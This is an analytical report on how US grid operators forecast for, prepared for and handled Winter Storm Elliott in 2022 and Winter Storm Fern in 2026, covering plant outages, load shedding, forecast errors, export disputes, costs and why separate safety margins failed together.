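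## Winter Storm Elliott, December 2022: what control rooms saw and did

Like Duke's meteorologists, staff at other utilities and grid operators expected trouble. TVA recognised on 14 December that an Arctic outbreak was likely over the Christmas weekend, and SPP and MISO identified the risk to their grids a day later. PJM ran a cold-weather drill on the 16th, and on the 19th its forecasters emailed dispatchers about coming blizzards and extreme cold.

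Ten days after the first warnings, operators in Tennessee, Kentucky and the Carolinas had cut off customers in the largest controlled load shedding recorded on the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that links most of the eastern and central United States. FERC and NERC put the cuts at more than 5,400 MW in total, though they happened at different times. PJM came close to cutting off customers but did not.

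Everyone knew when the storm would come and roughly how cold it would get, but not how many power plants would fail. At the worst point, failures during the storm had taken out 90,500 MW of generation. Plants already out of service brought the total to 127,000 MW, or 18 percent of the capacity planners had expected in the U.S. part of the interconnection that winter.

### Alerts that asked for little

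PJM issued a cold weather advisory for the western part of its area on 20 December and a stronger alert there on the 21st. It extended the alert to its whole area only on the morning of the 23rd, effective the next day. Its procedure triggers an alert at about 10°F (−12°C), and forecast temperatures for the eastern zones on the 23rd had stayed several degrees above that.

These notices told plant owners to protect equipment from freezing and to update PJM on what each unit could do. But FERC and NERC point out that owners did not have to respond to such alerts or confirm that their plants were ready. Before the storm, 99 percent of owners in PJM had confirmed completing a winter checklist. PJM also recommended, but did not require, a trial run for units that had stood idle in the autumn. Of the units that had not run in the four weeks before Elliott, 70.5 percent had a forced outage during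 it.

Besides sending notices, TVA committed every available unit seven days ahead, and SPP ordered slow-starting plants to run on each day of the holiday weekend. PJM did not call on its slow-starting plants or recall units from maintenance, because it thought it had far more capacity than it needed.

For 23 December, PJM counted on about 158,000 MW of capacity to meet a forecast peak of about 127,000 MW. The 31,000 MW margin included about 16,000 MW of quick-starting turbines that had no orders to run but whose owners had reported them available. PJM also expected some failures. It said that recent history suggested 5 to 10 percent of generation would fail in bitter cold, and that the worst forced outage rates of the previous two winters were 7.9 and 7.6 percent.

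In the 2014 polar vortex, however, PJM had lost 22 percent of its generating capacity. During Elliott it lost 24 percent, or about 46,000 MW. If PJM had used the 2014 rate, its outage estimate would have been only about 4,000 MW too low. ERCOT had made much the same mistake before 2021 by basing its worst case on recent winters and leaving out the 2011 freeze.

PJM had some reason to think that the experience of winter 2014 was out of date, because it had introduced the checklists and trial runs in response. After the Texas crisis, it had also asked gas producers in Appalachia, which supplies nearly all the gas its power stations burn, whether their wells could freeze as badly as those in Texas. They replied that their equipment was much better protected than that further south. PJM therefore assumed that freezing would reduce production by 2 to 3 billion cubic feet a day, but the actual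 loss was closer to 10 billion.

### How PJM lost its surplus on 23 December

By mid-morning on the 23rd, PJM was exporting almost 11,000 MW, and load was still low enough to mislead its forecasters about the next day. But at 10:14 a.m., operators already had to call on spinning reserve because plants were breaking down or failing to start while load rose.

| Hour ending | Outages (MW) | Load (MW) | Net exports (MW) |
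|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December, 5 a.m. | 13,449 | 88,237 | 7,517 |
| 1 p.m. | 24,032 | 115,048 | 8,283 |
| 4 p.m. | 28,351 | 119,375 | 6,032 |
| 6 p.m. | 33,040 | 130,856 | 1,527 |
| 10 p.m. | 36,054 | 133,096 | 3,274 |
| 24 December, 1 a.m. | 38,368 | 124,757 | 4,604 |
| 3 a.m. | 40,243 | 121,487 | 3,322 |
| 6 a.m. | 46,036 | 122,172 | 1,437 |

These PJM figures show outages growing by about 1,800 MW an hour through the afternoon. FERC and NERC, who collected data directly from plant owners, found that outages rose by more than 2,200 MW an hour from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., with each hour's increase roughly equal to the output of two large nuclear reactors.

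Between 5 a.m. and 6 p.m., outages in PJM rose by about 19,600 MW, and load that evening peaked about 9,000 MW above the forecast. Together these used up about 28,600 MW of the 31,000 MW surplus. The load forecast error was large, but it accounted for less than a third of the lost margin. PJM could have absorbed either the outages or the extra load alone without much difficulty.

The plants failed for several reasons at once. Between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., capacity lost to fuel problems in PJM rose from 597 to 9,014 MW, and losses to freezing rose from 2,625 to 10,770 MW. Mechanical and electrical faults, already the largest category, rose from 6,448 to 10,927 MW. About 70 percent of the capacity on forced outage was gas-fired.

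Operators usually heard about generator failures too late to plan around them. PJM reports that in 92 percent of forced outages, the owner gave less than an hour's notice or told PJM afterwards. Operators often expected a unit to start and only then discovered that it could not run. A third of the 186 units that failed to start were gas units with too little fuel or none.

PJM staff checked pipeline notices every day, but the notices often came many hours after problems began at upstream wells and processing plants. On the morning of December 23, pipeline companies were still telling PJM that their lines were full and their systems ready.

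Shortly after 4 p.m., PJM's operators began cutting exports. They were watching area control error, which shows whether a grid operator is supplying as much power as it should at that moment. A negative value means it is supplying too little and drawing the shortfall from neighbouring grids. At 4:57, PJM asked grid operators in the northeastern United States and Canada for 1,000 MW of shared reserves. About a minute later, a unit producing at least 850 MW failed. NERC's rules gave PJM 15 minutes to recover from such a loss, and it took 15 minutes and 52 seconds. By 5:34, the area control error was approaching −3,000 MW.

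PJM had declared EEA 2 at 5:30. It ordered plants to run above their normal maximum, which added about 2,300 MW, and called for demand response. Other measures were no longer available:

- About 3,000 MW of slow-starting plants could not start in time.
- Another 1,692 MW was under maintenance, and PJM could recall those units only with 72 hours' notice. To have them for the evening peak, it would have had to decide on the evening of the 20th, the day of its first advisory.
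- Some demand response needed two hours' notice and would have arrived after the peak.

PJM got through the evening without load shedding, though its operators later said they had barely avoided it.

### Demand response that did not arrive

| | 23 December | 24 December |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction PJM expected (MW) | 4,336 | About 7,400 |
| Reduction it got (MW) | About 1,100 | About 2,400 |
| Share delivered | About 25% | About 32% |

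Utility Dive gives the same figures for each day. FERC and NERC compare the 7,400 MW expected on the 24th with 3,500 MW delivered, but their footnote shows that 3,500 MW is the total for both days, so the comparison makes the programmes look more reliable than they were.

The companies that sign up customers and manage their reductions provided the expected figures, and were supposed to allow for customers already using little power. Many businesses were probably closed or winding down for Christmas, so they had less to switch off, but PJM's figures do not show how much of the gap this explains.

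Operators could not see customers' reductions in demand as they happened, and PJM calculated them later from meter data. When operators called on every programme at 4:20 a.m. on the 24th, they expected about 7,400 MW. They did not know that customers had delivered only a quarter of the expected reduction the evening before. If they had known, they could have planned on about 1,900 MW, much closer to what they got.

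### The morning of 24 December

PJM's plan for the 24th looked even safer than its plan for the 23rd. It showed 155,700 MW of capacity against a forecast peak load of 121,723 MW, a surplus of about 34,000 MW. Planners had responded to the first day's failures by committing about 6,000 MW more than the day-ahead market had scheduled. But they still relied on owners' reports of which plants could run, and about 6,000 MW of the plants they called for that morning did not start on time.

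PJM's operators also could not pump any water into high reservoirs overnight, because load stayed so high and so many plants were out. They normally pump after midnight and release the water through turbines in the morning. The lowest load that night was about 40,000 MW above the highest overnight low PJM had seen on that date in the previous ten years.

At 4:25 a.m., operators again ordered plants to exceed their normal maximum output. At about the same time, frequency across the Eastern Interconnection fell to its lowest point of the storm, a one-minute average of 59.936 Hz. That was far above Texas's low in 2021, but FERC and NERC were concerned that one more large failure might have made the interconnection unstable.

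At 7:30, PJM told the companies that own its transmission lines to be ready to cut off customers. The only milder step left was a small voltage reduction that would have lowered load by about 1.3 percent, and PJM held it back in case more plants failed. New York's grid operator sent power, and PJM briefly became a net importer. PJM met a morning peak of about 130,000 MW at 8:30.

### The utilities that cut off customers

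TVA committed all its plants early, which PJM had not done, but it still had to shed load. Its winter assessment allowed for 2,800 MW of unplanned outages, and 2,498 MW was already out when 23 December began, before the cold arrived. Nearly 6,000 MW more failed by 8 a.m. TVA had no idle plants to replace the lost capacity and had to rely on its neighbours.

Imports from MISO, Duke, Southern Company and PJM let TVA meet demand for a few hours. PJM then halved its 500 MW delivery because the flow was overloading equipment on its own network. Louisville Gas and Electric and Kentucky Utilities (LG&E/KU) sent 243 MW, but at 10:31 a.m. TVA ordered load shedding for the first time in its history.

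That evening LG&E/KU itself asked for help. It had taken sensible precautions, adding five percent to its load forecast and bringing back nearly all its plants from planned maintenance. Just after 1 p.m., it lost about 900 MW of generation because of low gas pressure, which had begun dropping below contract levels at two of its gas-fired stations twelve hours earlier. PJM cut off a 400 MW import to LG&E/KU at 4:29 p.m., and TVA agreed to replace it. TVA took the 400 MW back when its own imports fell, and LG&E/KU began cutting off customers.

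The table covers the largest cuts, with all times in Eastern time.

| Utility | First order | Largest cut (MW) | What had gone wrong | End of the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVA | 23 December, 10:31 a.m. | About 1,500 | 6,500 MW of outages, imports shrinking | Restoration ordered at 12:43 p.m. |
| LG&E/KU | 23 December, 5:58 p.m. | Over 300 | Gas pressure low, imports withdrawn | All customers back by 10:11 p.m. |
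| TVA | 24 December, 5:51 a.m. | About 3,200 | More outages, imports cut again | Last order lifted at 11:30 a.m. |
| Duke Energy Progress | 24 December, 6:25 a.m. | 961 | Purchased power cut, another plant lost | All customers back by 8:43 a.m. |
| Duke Energy Carolinas | 24 December, 6:27 a.m. | 1,000 | Outages rising, PJM's exports cut | Last circuits back at 3:45 p.m. |

LG&E/KU's cuts affected 54,637 customers, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Electronic Investigation of Louisville Gas and Electric Company and Kentucky Utilities Company*. The commission opened the case a year after the storm to determine whether the utilities or their officers were at fault and, if so, whether they had acted wilfully. In its opening order, the commission attributed the cuts to unavailable plants, reduced output and lost imports, and noted that the plant failures behind the lost imports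 had happened in other operators' areas, outside its jurisdiction.

Duke's case differed because the load forecast error was a larger part of the problem. For very cold days, Duke usually took the highest of three vendors' forecasts or looked for a similar day in the past. Its forecast for the 24th was still about 3,270 MW too low, which was more than the roughly 2,000 MW of generation its two Carolina utilities lost overnight. The utilities had also assumed that 2.5 percent of capacity would be on forced outage, but about 6 percent was already out unplanned before the cold reached them.

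Duke also had very little time. On the evening of the 23rd, Duke Energy Carolinas was still sending emergency power to TVA. The next morning, Duke Energy Progress went from its first emergency alert to load shedding in 48 minutes.

Duke had problems with its automated load-shedding tool when restoring power, and staff at Duke Energy Carolinas had to reconnect the last circuits by hand. They finished at 3:45 p.m., nearly six hours after the utility had ordered power restored, so some customers remained without power long after the shortage had ended. Duke Energy Progress finished 29 minutes after it began restoring power.

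Outside help mattered for Southern Company. It declared EEA 2 at 6:25 a.m. on December 24, received 1,000 MW from Florida at 7:00, and did not need to cut off any customers.

### Where recognition failed

Operators sometimes did not see that a forecast was wrong, most clearly when PJM lowered its load forecast on the 23rd for the next day. PJM also missed a warning that its own plants might fail. TVA's plants were failing in large numbers before dawn on the 23rd, and PJM knew TVA was in trouble because PJM began sending it emergency power at 6:30 a.m. The same cold was moving towards PJM, yet PJM kept counting on its own plants. It may have had good reasons to expect them to do better than TVA's, but by 10:14 it had evidence of its own that they were failing.

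More often, operators knew the forecast was probably wrong but did not know by how much. PJM raised its load forecast on the 22nd and committed extra plants for the 24th. LG&E/KU added its five percent, and Duke favoured the highest available forecast. These adjustments were all in the right direction but too small.

In other cases operators understood the danger but had nothing left to use. TVA reached that point on the morning of the 23rd. By that evening it was too late for PJM to bring on its slow-starting plants, which it could have ordered to start earlier. TVA's early start of its plants didn't prevent load shedding, but with fewer plants running it would probably have had to cut off more people.

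The inquiries give firmer evidence for this last kind of failure than for the others, because they record when plants failed and which measures operators could still use, but seldom what operators believed.

### Should PJM have exported less?

PJM says in its defence that it served all its own customers and still helped its neighbours. It exported power to TVA, Duke and LG&E/KU during hours when they were shedding load, and says those utilities would probably have had to cut off more people without it. PJM also reduced exports when it ran short, by almost 14,000 megawatt-hours on 23 December and more than 45,000 on 24 December.

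The exports became contentious partly because plants owed penalties if they failed to deliver when PJM declared an emergency. Owners could argue that they should not have to pay if PJM could have avoided the emergency by exporting less.

PJM responds that stopping its lower-priority exports on the evening of the 23rd would not have replaced its emergency measures. The measures provided about 3,472 MW, while those exports were 1,241 MW in one hour and 1,683 MW in the next, so stopping them all would still have left a gap of at least 1,789 MW. This argument is persuasive if PJM needed everything the measures provided, which is likely given how low its reserves had fallen.

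Critics had a better case against PJM's planning. *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance* (Sotkiewicz, 2023) gives import figures for nine of PJM's ten highest winter peaks. PJM was a net importer in eight of those nine, by as much as 9,432 MW. It nevertheless planned to have enough power for its own customers and for neighbours who relied on it. The past peaks suggested that PJM would need imports itself in severe cold, and Elliott was cold enough to leave most of the grids that usually supplied it short of power as well.

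PJM's overnight exports are also open to criticism. PJM chose to limit its export cuts after midnight because its southern neighbours were already at risk of losing power, and it acknowledges that this reduced its ability to refill its reservoirs. It gave up some protection for its own morning peak to help them. The choice looks good in hindsight because PJM got through the morning, but it might have looked reckless if one more large plant had failed.

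The dispute ended without a clear answer. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Info* page reports that FERC approved a settlement between PJM and 81 other parties, which resolved all the penalty complaints.

### Planning for more than one forecast

FERC and NERC argue that planning around one load forecast, with room for losing a plant or two, is too narrow for extreme cold. They want operators to consider a wider range of outcomes several days ahead, including different levels of load, plant failures, fuel supply and transmission limits, and the chance that neighbouring grids will be in trouble too.

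The table uses PJM's figures for 23 December as an example. It starts from the 158,000 MW PJM expected to have and shows the surplus before subtracting exports and required reserves.

| Further outages (MW) | Load of 127,000 MW | Load of 132,000 MW | Load of 136,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31,000 | 26,000 | 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 21,000 | 16,000 | 12,000 |
| 20,000 | 11,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
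| 30,000 | 1,000 | −4,000 | −8,000 |

PJM planned for something near the top left and ended up near the 2,000 MW case. Seeing that outcome as a possibility on the 20th, even without predicting it exactly, could have been enough reason to recall plants from maintenance and prepare the slow-starting ones. FERC and NERC say PJM could have called on slow-starting plants if it had known how many gas units were likely to fail.

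They anticipate the objection that they are bringing the probability methods of long-range planning into the control room. They reply that operators have repeatedly faced conditions in cold weather that were far from what they expected. That is a good reason to look at more cases, but operators still have to decide which cases justify the cost of running extra plants, and a planner can always invent one bad enough to justify another plant. Even if PJM had started every slow plant and brought back every recallable unit, it would have gained only about 4,700 MW.

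So operators also need to decide in advance what would make them act. After the storm, PJM said it would look for conditions that should trigger larger reserves before the operating day. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations* (2024) reports that PJM and its members adopted all 30 recommendations from its review as tasks and completed some of them before the next winter.

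## Winter Storm Fern, January 2026: forecasts that were too high

Three years after Elliott, grid operators in the eastern and central United States faced another long freeze, and this time most of the large forecast errors were overestimates. Winter Storm Fern brought snow, ice and severe cold between 23 and 27 January 2026, and much of the region stayed cold into February. PJM expected load on the 27th to exceed its winter record by more than 3,000 MW. Instead, load peaked about 7,500 MW below the record.

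No grid operator cut off customers for lack of supply. NERC's chief executive told a congressional subcommittee that about a million people lost power because ice brought down trees and local lines (Robb, 2026, *Testimony of James B. Robb*).

### Forecasts and peaks

The PJM figures below come from PJM's preliminary review, *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026), and the Texas figures come from a monthly report by ERCOT (2026).

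| Operator | Forecast peak (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, 27 January, five days ahead | 147,347 | About 136,400 | 8.0% |
| PJM, 27 January, day ahead | 147,242 | About 136,400 | 7.9% |
| PJM, 28 January, day ahead | 144,440 | About 136,600 | 5.7% |
| ERCOT, storm peak | About 84,500 | About 75,600 | 11.8% |

Forecasts usually improve as the day approaches, but PJM's day-ahead forecast for the 27th was only about 100 MW lower than the one it made on the 22nd. The underlying weather forecasts stayed too cold all week.

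In *System Operations Report*, PJM engineers Smith and Kimmel (2026) put the day-ahead errors for the 27th and 28th slightly lower, at 7.65 and 5.41 percent. They give PJM's average peak error for all of January as 1.87 percent, well within the usual three percent target, even though the month included an error of more than 10,000 MW.

The size of ERCOT's error depends on whether demand includes the power use that large customers cut. ERCOT assumed in its forecast that these customers would not cut their use, but many did. It estimated the cuts at about 8,965 MW, including 4,200 MW in oil and gas operations and 4,100 MW in cryptocurrency mining. Adding them back gave an adjusted peak of 84,558 MW, which almost exactly matched the forecast. These figures imply that the grid actually served about 75,600 MW.

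MISO's forecasts erred in both directions. On 26 January, Micek (2026) reported for S&P Global that MISO, like PJM, expected to break its winter record. Load peaked at 105 GW the next day, below the 107 GW reached a year earlier, so if MISO had forecast a record for that day, its forecast was at least two percent too high. But on 24 January, during an emergency, demand exceeded MISO's forecast, according to RTO Insider's *MISO Details Pricing Issues, Slow Market Solves During Winter Max Gen Emergency* (2026).

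### Milder weather, closed schools and caution

PJM forecast an average temperature of 3°F (−16°C) across its area for January 27, but the actual average was 10°F (−12°C). After adjusting for wind, the error was six degrees Fahrenheit.

PJM's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the temperature error contributed. To justify its 147,000 MW forecast, PJM started from its record of almost 144,000 MW, set in January 2025, and added about 2,000 MW for demand growth and 2,000 MW because the 27th was expected to be two degrees colder. At 1,000 MW per degree, the temperature error accounts for about 6,000 MW of the 10,900 MW overforecast. But load can respond more strongly. Between 21 and 22 January 2025, the wind-adjusted temperature fell by two degrees and peak load rose by 4,600 MW. At that rate, temperature would explain more than the whole error.

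School and office closures are hard to account for in a day-ahead load forecast. PJM publishes its forecast by 1 p.m., but schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., and load peaks between 7 and 9 a.m. PJM also has no common source of closure data and no good way to convert closures into megawatts. Load on the 29th was 2,600 MW higher than on the 27th, although the wind-adjusted temperature was a degree milder. Reopened schools could explain the increase, but so could buildings that had been losing heat for two more days.

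ERCOT's explanations are difficult to reconcile. Its *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), dated 28 January, attributed the low demand mainly to closures and to cloud that kept parts of Texas slightly warmer than expected. Yet the cuts by large customers given in its monthly report already account for the entire gap. If cloud and closures also lowered demand, load without any of the three would have been above ERCOT's forecast, and the model's forecast was too low for the weather it was given. Alternatively, ERCOT overestimated the cuts. It said it was still analysing the difference.

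Forecasters may also have overestimated demand on purpose. Miller (2026), in *Winter Storm Fern's Impacts on Power Markets*, wrote that balancing authorities often have an incentive to overestimate demand, and the under-forecasts of 2022 gave them another reason. The evidence that PJM habitually forecasts too high is weak, though. Its peak forecast missed by more than three percent on four days in January. Three of those forecasts were too high, but the one for the 12th was 3.56 percent too low because the weather was colder than expected.

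A backcast could isolate the error that came from the temperature forecast, and from the cloud forecast if the load model uses cloud as an input. The remaining error would still combine the effects of closures, large customers' cuts in electricity use and faults in the model. To detect deliberate bias, investigators would need to compare the models' raw output with the forecast that staff published. PJM's review reports the temperature errors but contains no backcast. ERCOT's adjusted peak is not a backcast, because it adds back the electricity use that customers cut but doesn't correct for the weather.

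### Acting before the cold arrived

PJM took several precautions before Fern that it had not taken before Elliott. On 21 January it told owners to bring plants back from maintenance by the 25th, giving them more than the 72 hours' notice they needed. On the 22nd it declared conservative operations for the whole area, starting on the 24th.

PJM also had to decide by 9 a.m. on Friday the 23rd which gas plants would run until Tuesday morning, because of the way traders sell weekend gas. The record was expected on Tuesday, so PJM made this expensive decision using a forecast that would be four or five days old by then.

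Starting plants early also avoids some cold-weather failures. *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), a presentation by PJM's independent market monitor, reports a survey of plant owners about temperature limits. According to the owners, about 9,000 MW of plants cannot start reliably between 10 and 20°F (−12 and −7°C), but only about 4,000 MW cannot keep running in that range.

Fewer plants failed than during Elliott. Romero Luna found that fuel-related outages in PJM peaked at about 1,600 MW, down from 9,500 MW, and credits PJM's precautions. Gas producers probably deserve some of the credit too, since production in the Northeast fell by about 5 percent during Fern, compared with 30 percent during Elliott. Equipment failures, which buying fuel early does not prevent, fell by a smaller proportion, from 28,000 to 18,000 MW.

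The cold spells of January 2025 had already tested some of these changes. FERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events*, a joint review with NERC, covers four named storms between 3 and 24 January. Utility Dive reported that several operators declared conservative operations earlier than in past storms. PJM exported 7,650 MW during a period of peak demand, and batteries in Texas supplied 3,800 MW at peak times.

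Plant outages in early 2026 were about as large as those in January 2025, according to FERC. A second good result makes it less likely that the first was luck. But PJM's lowest wind-adjusted temperature was 0°F (−18°C) both times, compared with −7°F (−22°C) during Elliott, so neither storm tested its plants in equally severe cold. The improvement also wasn't obvious over the whole winter of 2024–25, when forced outages were consistent with past performance, according to NERC's *2025 Cold Weather Data Collection and Analysis Informational Filing* (2025).

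### How MISO ran short

MISO had switched from holding the same amount of reserves every day to sizing them with a machine-learning model. According to a MISO workshop presentation, the model predicts net uncertainty, the combined error MISO should expect from sources such as plant availability, fuel supply and trade with neighbours. The model labels each hour of the next day low, medium or high. Staff use the labels to decide how much spare capacity to commit, according to MRO (2026), the regional reliability body. Hours labelled high also get a larger requirement for capacity that can respond within 30 minutes.

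MISO staff judged in *Operationalizing Uncertainty* that the model had performed well during Winter Storm Enzo in January 2025. Figures in MISO's *Missouri Public Service Commission Update* (2026) show that Fern was a different kind of storm.

| GW | Heather, January 2024 | Enzo, January 2025 | Fern, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak load | 105 | 107 | 105 |
| Additional unplanned outages | 4 | 10 | 6 |
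| Average daily wind output | 20.0 | 15.4 | 3.1 |
| Largest flow between north and south | 2.6, southward | 2.7, southward | 4.0, northward |

Load and the additional outages were not exceptional, but wind farms produced about 12 GW less than during Enzo. The north also needed power from the south, the reverse of the two earlier storms. Some of MISO's reserves were stranded in the south, and its software could not distinguish them from reserves it could deliver. This resembles the kind of distribution shift in which familiar inputs occur in a new combination. Even if MISO chooses a cautious percentile when it sizes reserves, it has to estimate that percentile from past errors.

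Plant owners made the shortage harder to manage. On 23 January, they significantly lengthened the stated start-up times of 29 combustion turbines in the north and centre. Thirteen of these turbines stayed under the 24-hour limit for full capacity credit, so they kept that credit despite becoming much less useful in an emergency.

Before dawn on the 24th, MISO declared EEA 2. It called on about 2 GW of demand response and similar resources, and PJM sold it up to 3 GW of emergency power. PJM fell below its reserve requirement for a few minutes that morning, partly because of exports.

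MISO has since said that its uncertainty model needs improvement and that it must plan for every hour of the day instead of concentrating on the peak, a lesson California learned in 2020.

### What the high forecasts cost

PJM's day-ahead market, like California's, is based on the demand buyers submit, so PJM has to order extra plants to run when its own forecast is higher. If market prices don't cover those plants' costs, other market participants pay the difference, which is called uplift. The table compares the demand buyers submitted and PJM's forecast with the actual peak, using PJM's preliminary data.

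| January | PJM's forecast | Buyers' demand | Uplift ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 2.8% too high | 2.7% too low | 137 |
| 27 | 7.9% too high | 0.6% too high | 203 |
| 28 | 5.7% too high | 2.5% too low | 166 |
| 29 | 1.7% too high | 2.2% too low | 77 |
| 30 | 2.3% too high | 4.2% too low | 40 |

On average, buyers' figures were closer to actual demand than PJM's forecast was, the opposite of what happened in California in 2020. But their figures were consistently several percent below PJM's, so they would be more accurate on any day when PJM's forecast was far too high. If PJM had planned around the buyers' figure for the 30th, it would have been almost 5,900 MW short.

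Romero Luna puts total uplift at $805 million over the ten days from 24 January. PJM had spent $53.5 million on similar precautions during a storm in January 2024, according to RTO Insider's *Winter Storm Gerri*. Nobody has shown how much of the 2026 bill came from over-forecasting. The forecast for the 26th was less than three percent too high, yet uplift that day was $137 million. PJM would have faced much of the cost even with a perfect forecast, because gas was extremely expensive and many plants had to run all weekend to be sure of having fuel on Tuesday.

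The total is about $12 for each person in PJM's area, which seems a reasonable price for avoiding a blackout, if the precautions did avoid one. Some of those paying disagree, including Monongahela Power, a FirstEnergy utility that is trying to recoup $145 million and contends that PJM's advance scheduling may have broken PJM's own rules. PJM asked FERC to dismiss the complaint as a "fishing expedition" (Howland, 2026, *PJM urges FERC to dismiss Mon Power 'fishing expedition'*).

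Romero Luna blames the capacity rules, which let a plant receive capacity payments even if it needs 48 hours to start, must then run for 96 hours, or cannot start below 10°F. PJM has to commit such plants early, when its forecasts are least accurate. The market monitor wants PJM either to accept and document these early decisions or to require plants to be able to start within the day-ahead market's schedule.

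The response to the storm had drawbacks besides its cost. Thirty-nine generating units in PJM ran beyond the limits in their environmental permits, for a combined 1,035 hours, under a federal emergency order. PJM also held back about 5 GW of oil-fired turbines to save their fuel for the coming peaks, which were smaller than it expected.

### A design temperature drawn from past winters

Since the Texas crisis, NERC has made winter protection mandatory for power plants. Its cold-weather standard, EOP-012, requires owners to calculate an Extreme Cold Weather Temperature for each site and prepare their plants for it. This temperature is the 0.2 percentile of hourly temperatures in December, January and February since the start of 2000.

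Those three months contain about 2,160 hours, so 0.2 percent of them works out to a little over four hours per winter, on average, when a site should be below its value. But cold hours come in clusters. A single freeze could keep a site below its value for 24 hours, more than five winters' worth, and those would probably be the hours when people needed the most heating.

This is a far better use of history than ERCOT's three recent winters because it covers more than 25 years, including the freezes of 2011, 2021 and 2022. But it leaves out the Texas freezes of 1983 and 1989, and a run of mild winters would raise the calculated value even if the worst possible freeze were no milder. The standard still relies on the historical record, though less heavily, and by design it does not cover the coldest hours.

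Owners can also declare that a unit cannot meet the requirement. NERC found that most of these declarations were for wind and solar farms, whose owners said no commercially viable protection existed. NERC also wants to review how accurate the temperature calculations are in parts of the South, and the gaps between some plants' calculated values and the lowest temperatures at which their owners say they can run.

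### Strong performance and a near-miss

In September, FERC and NERC published their joint review of early 2026. FERC described "strong performance" with no significant disruptions when it announced the review, and credited earlier recommendations, the new standards, advance commitment of plants and federal emergency orders. Howland (2026) reports in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* that transfers between regions also played a key role in avoiding planned blackouts. The agencies still listed load forecasting among the things that need to improve.

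Robb had called Fern a "near-miss" in March, and in the September announcement he said that several problems had brought the system "close to the edge". Operators declared 26 Energy Emergency Alerts between 24 January and 3 February, two of them at level 3, the highest. FERC and NERC's judgment describes the outcome and Robb's describes how much room was left, so both can be right. Both also come from interested parties. FERC and NERC were assessing the effects of their own recommendations and standards, while Robb was asking Congress for faster construction of power plants and lines.

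Some of the evidence of improvement is solid. ERCOT served a load about as high as the one it had failed to serve in February 2021, without declaring an emergency. PJM's average load over the ten days was 5.6 percent higher than in any other ten-day period in its history, so Fern was a severe test of endurance.

Fern was a weaker test of peak demand. New England's peak of 20,182 MW was only slightly above what its operator had expected for a normal winter, according to ISO New England's *Winter 2025/2026 recap* (2026). New York's peak of 24,317 MW was within one percent of its baseline forecast for the season (NYSRC, 2026). Low demand also helped in ways largely unrelated to repairs. In Texas, it reduced the need to discharge batteries on the evening of January 25, which left more stored energy for the next morning.

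PJM's high forecast gave it a similar margin. It had prepared for about 147,000 MW of demand and had to serve 136,400 MW. If another 10,000 MW of its plants had failed, it might still have met demand, and the repairs would have looked successful.

Colder weather would have raised both demand and plant failures at the same time. In the survey Romero Luna cites, plants totalling 27,516 MW have operating limits between 0 and 10°F (−18 and −12°C), compared with 3,948 MW between 10 and 20°F. The average temperature on 27 January was about 10°F, seven degrees warmer than forecast. Many of the plants most likely to fail in a worse storm were therefore never exposed to the temperatures at which their owners expect trouble.

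## Why separate safety margins failed together

Operators had more than one safeguard in each of these crises. They held reserves, allowed for breakdowns, and expected to buy power from neighbours or call on demand response. Several of these safeguards then failed within hours of each other, and in South Australia within seconds.

| Event | What left its past range | Safeguard operators relied on | What disabled it | When operators recognised the problem | Options left |
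|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia, 2016 | Number of voltage dips in two minutes | Imports, then automatic load shedding | Wind farms cut output together, and frequency fell too fast | After the collapse | None |
| California, 2020 | August heat, but not peak load | 15 percent margin and imports | Sunset, heat in neighbouring states, a software fault that let exports through | The day before | Emergency purchases, demand response, load shedding |
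| Texas, 2021 | Plant failures and load | Winter reserves | Frozen equipment and lost gas supply | Load: the weekend before. Plant failures: after midnight | Demand response, load shedding |
| Elliott, 2022: PJM | Plant failures, and load for the time of year | A 31,000 MW surplus | Plants that failed with little or no notice | From mid-morning on 23 December | Export cuts, emergency output, demand response, shared reserves |
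| Elliott, 2022: TVA | Plant failures and winter load | Early start of every plant, then imports | The same cold in neighbouring areas | Before dawn on 23 December | Load shedding |
| Fern, 2026: MISO | Weak wind combined with northward power flows | Reserves sized by a machine-learning model | Some reserves were stranded in the south | Before dawn on 24 January | Demand response, emergency purchases |

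Most of the recognition times are inferred from what operators announced or ordered. PJM and MISO, the only two operators in the table that avoided load shedding, both received power from neighbouring grids that were in better condition.

### One cause, several failures

When one cause disables several safeguards, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Suppose two safeguards each fail on 5 days in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both fail on the same day about once in 400 days. But if severe cold makes both fail together on 4 of those days, they fail together on at least 4 days in 100, sixteen times as often. Testing each safeguard alone would not show the difference, because each still fails on 5 days in 100.

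A winter storm can weaken several of a grid's safeguards at once. Cold raises electricity demand for heating and freezes equipment at power stations and gas wells. Homes also burn more gas, and PJM explains that local gas companies can interrupt the supply to some power stations to keep serving homes, so a plant can lose its fuel even if no well has frozen. Neighbouring grids in the same weather have less power to sell.

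During Elliott, most grid operators had their highest load and their worst outages within several hours of each other. FERC and NERC found that load in the U.S. part of the Eastern Interconnection rose by 132,000 MW in 14 hours. About a fifth of the generation losses in the six-day storm came in the 12 hours after 6 a.m. on 23 December.

Before the winter, planners had mostly studied these problems separately. SERC, the reliability body for the Southeast, simulated an extreme-weather case in which PJM sent 12 GW to MISO's southern region. SERC tested whether the transmission lines could carry that much power, not whether PJM would have it to send. In another case, SERC raised load to at least 10 percent above the 50/50 forecast, but only in one subregion at a time.

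Individual utilities also counted on outside help. Santee Cooper expected 5,237 MW of capacity and 626 MW of demand response against an extreme load of 6,000 MW, which left it 137 MW short before any unexpected failures. It planned to cover larger shortfalls with imports and a reserve-sharing group in the Carolinas. This works if one member runs short, but all the members were in the path of the same storm.

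Planners had some evidence that other regions would be able to help in a cold spell. FERC and NERC note that in the cold spells of 2018 and 2021, distant regions with milder weather had power to spare. Gas supplies in different regions had also seemed independent of each other. According to PJM (2023), the February 2021 storm reduced gas production in Texas and the Southwest but not in Appalachia. During Winter Storm Fern, strong winds let SPP export as much as 3,500 MW, as RTO Insider's *January 2026 winter storm* (2026) reported. A planner who averages over storms like these will expect too much outside help in a storm that hits every region at once.

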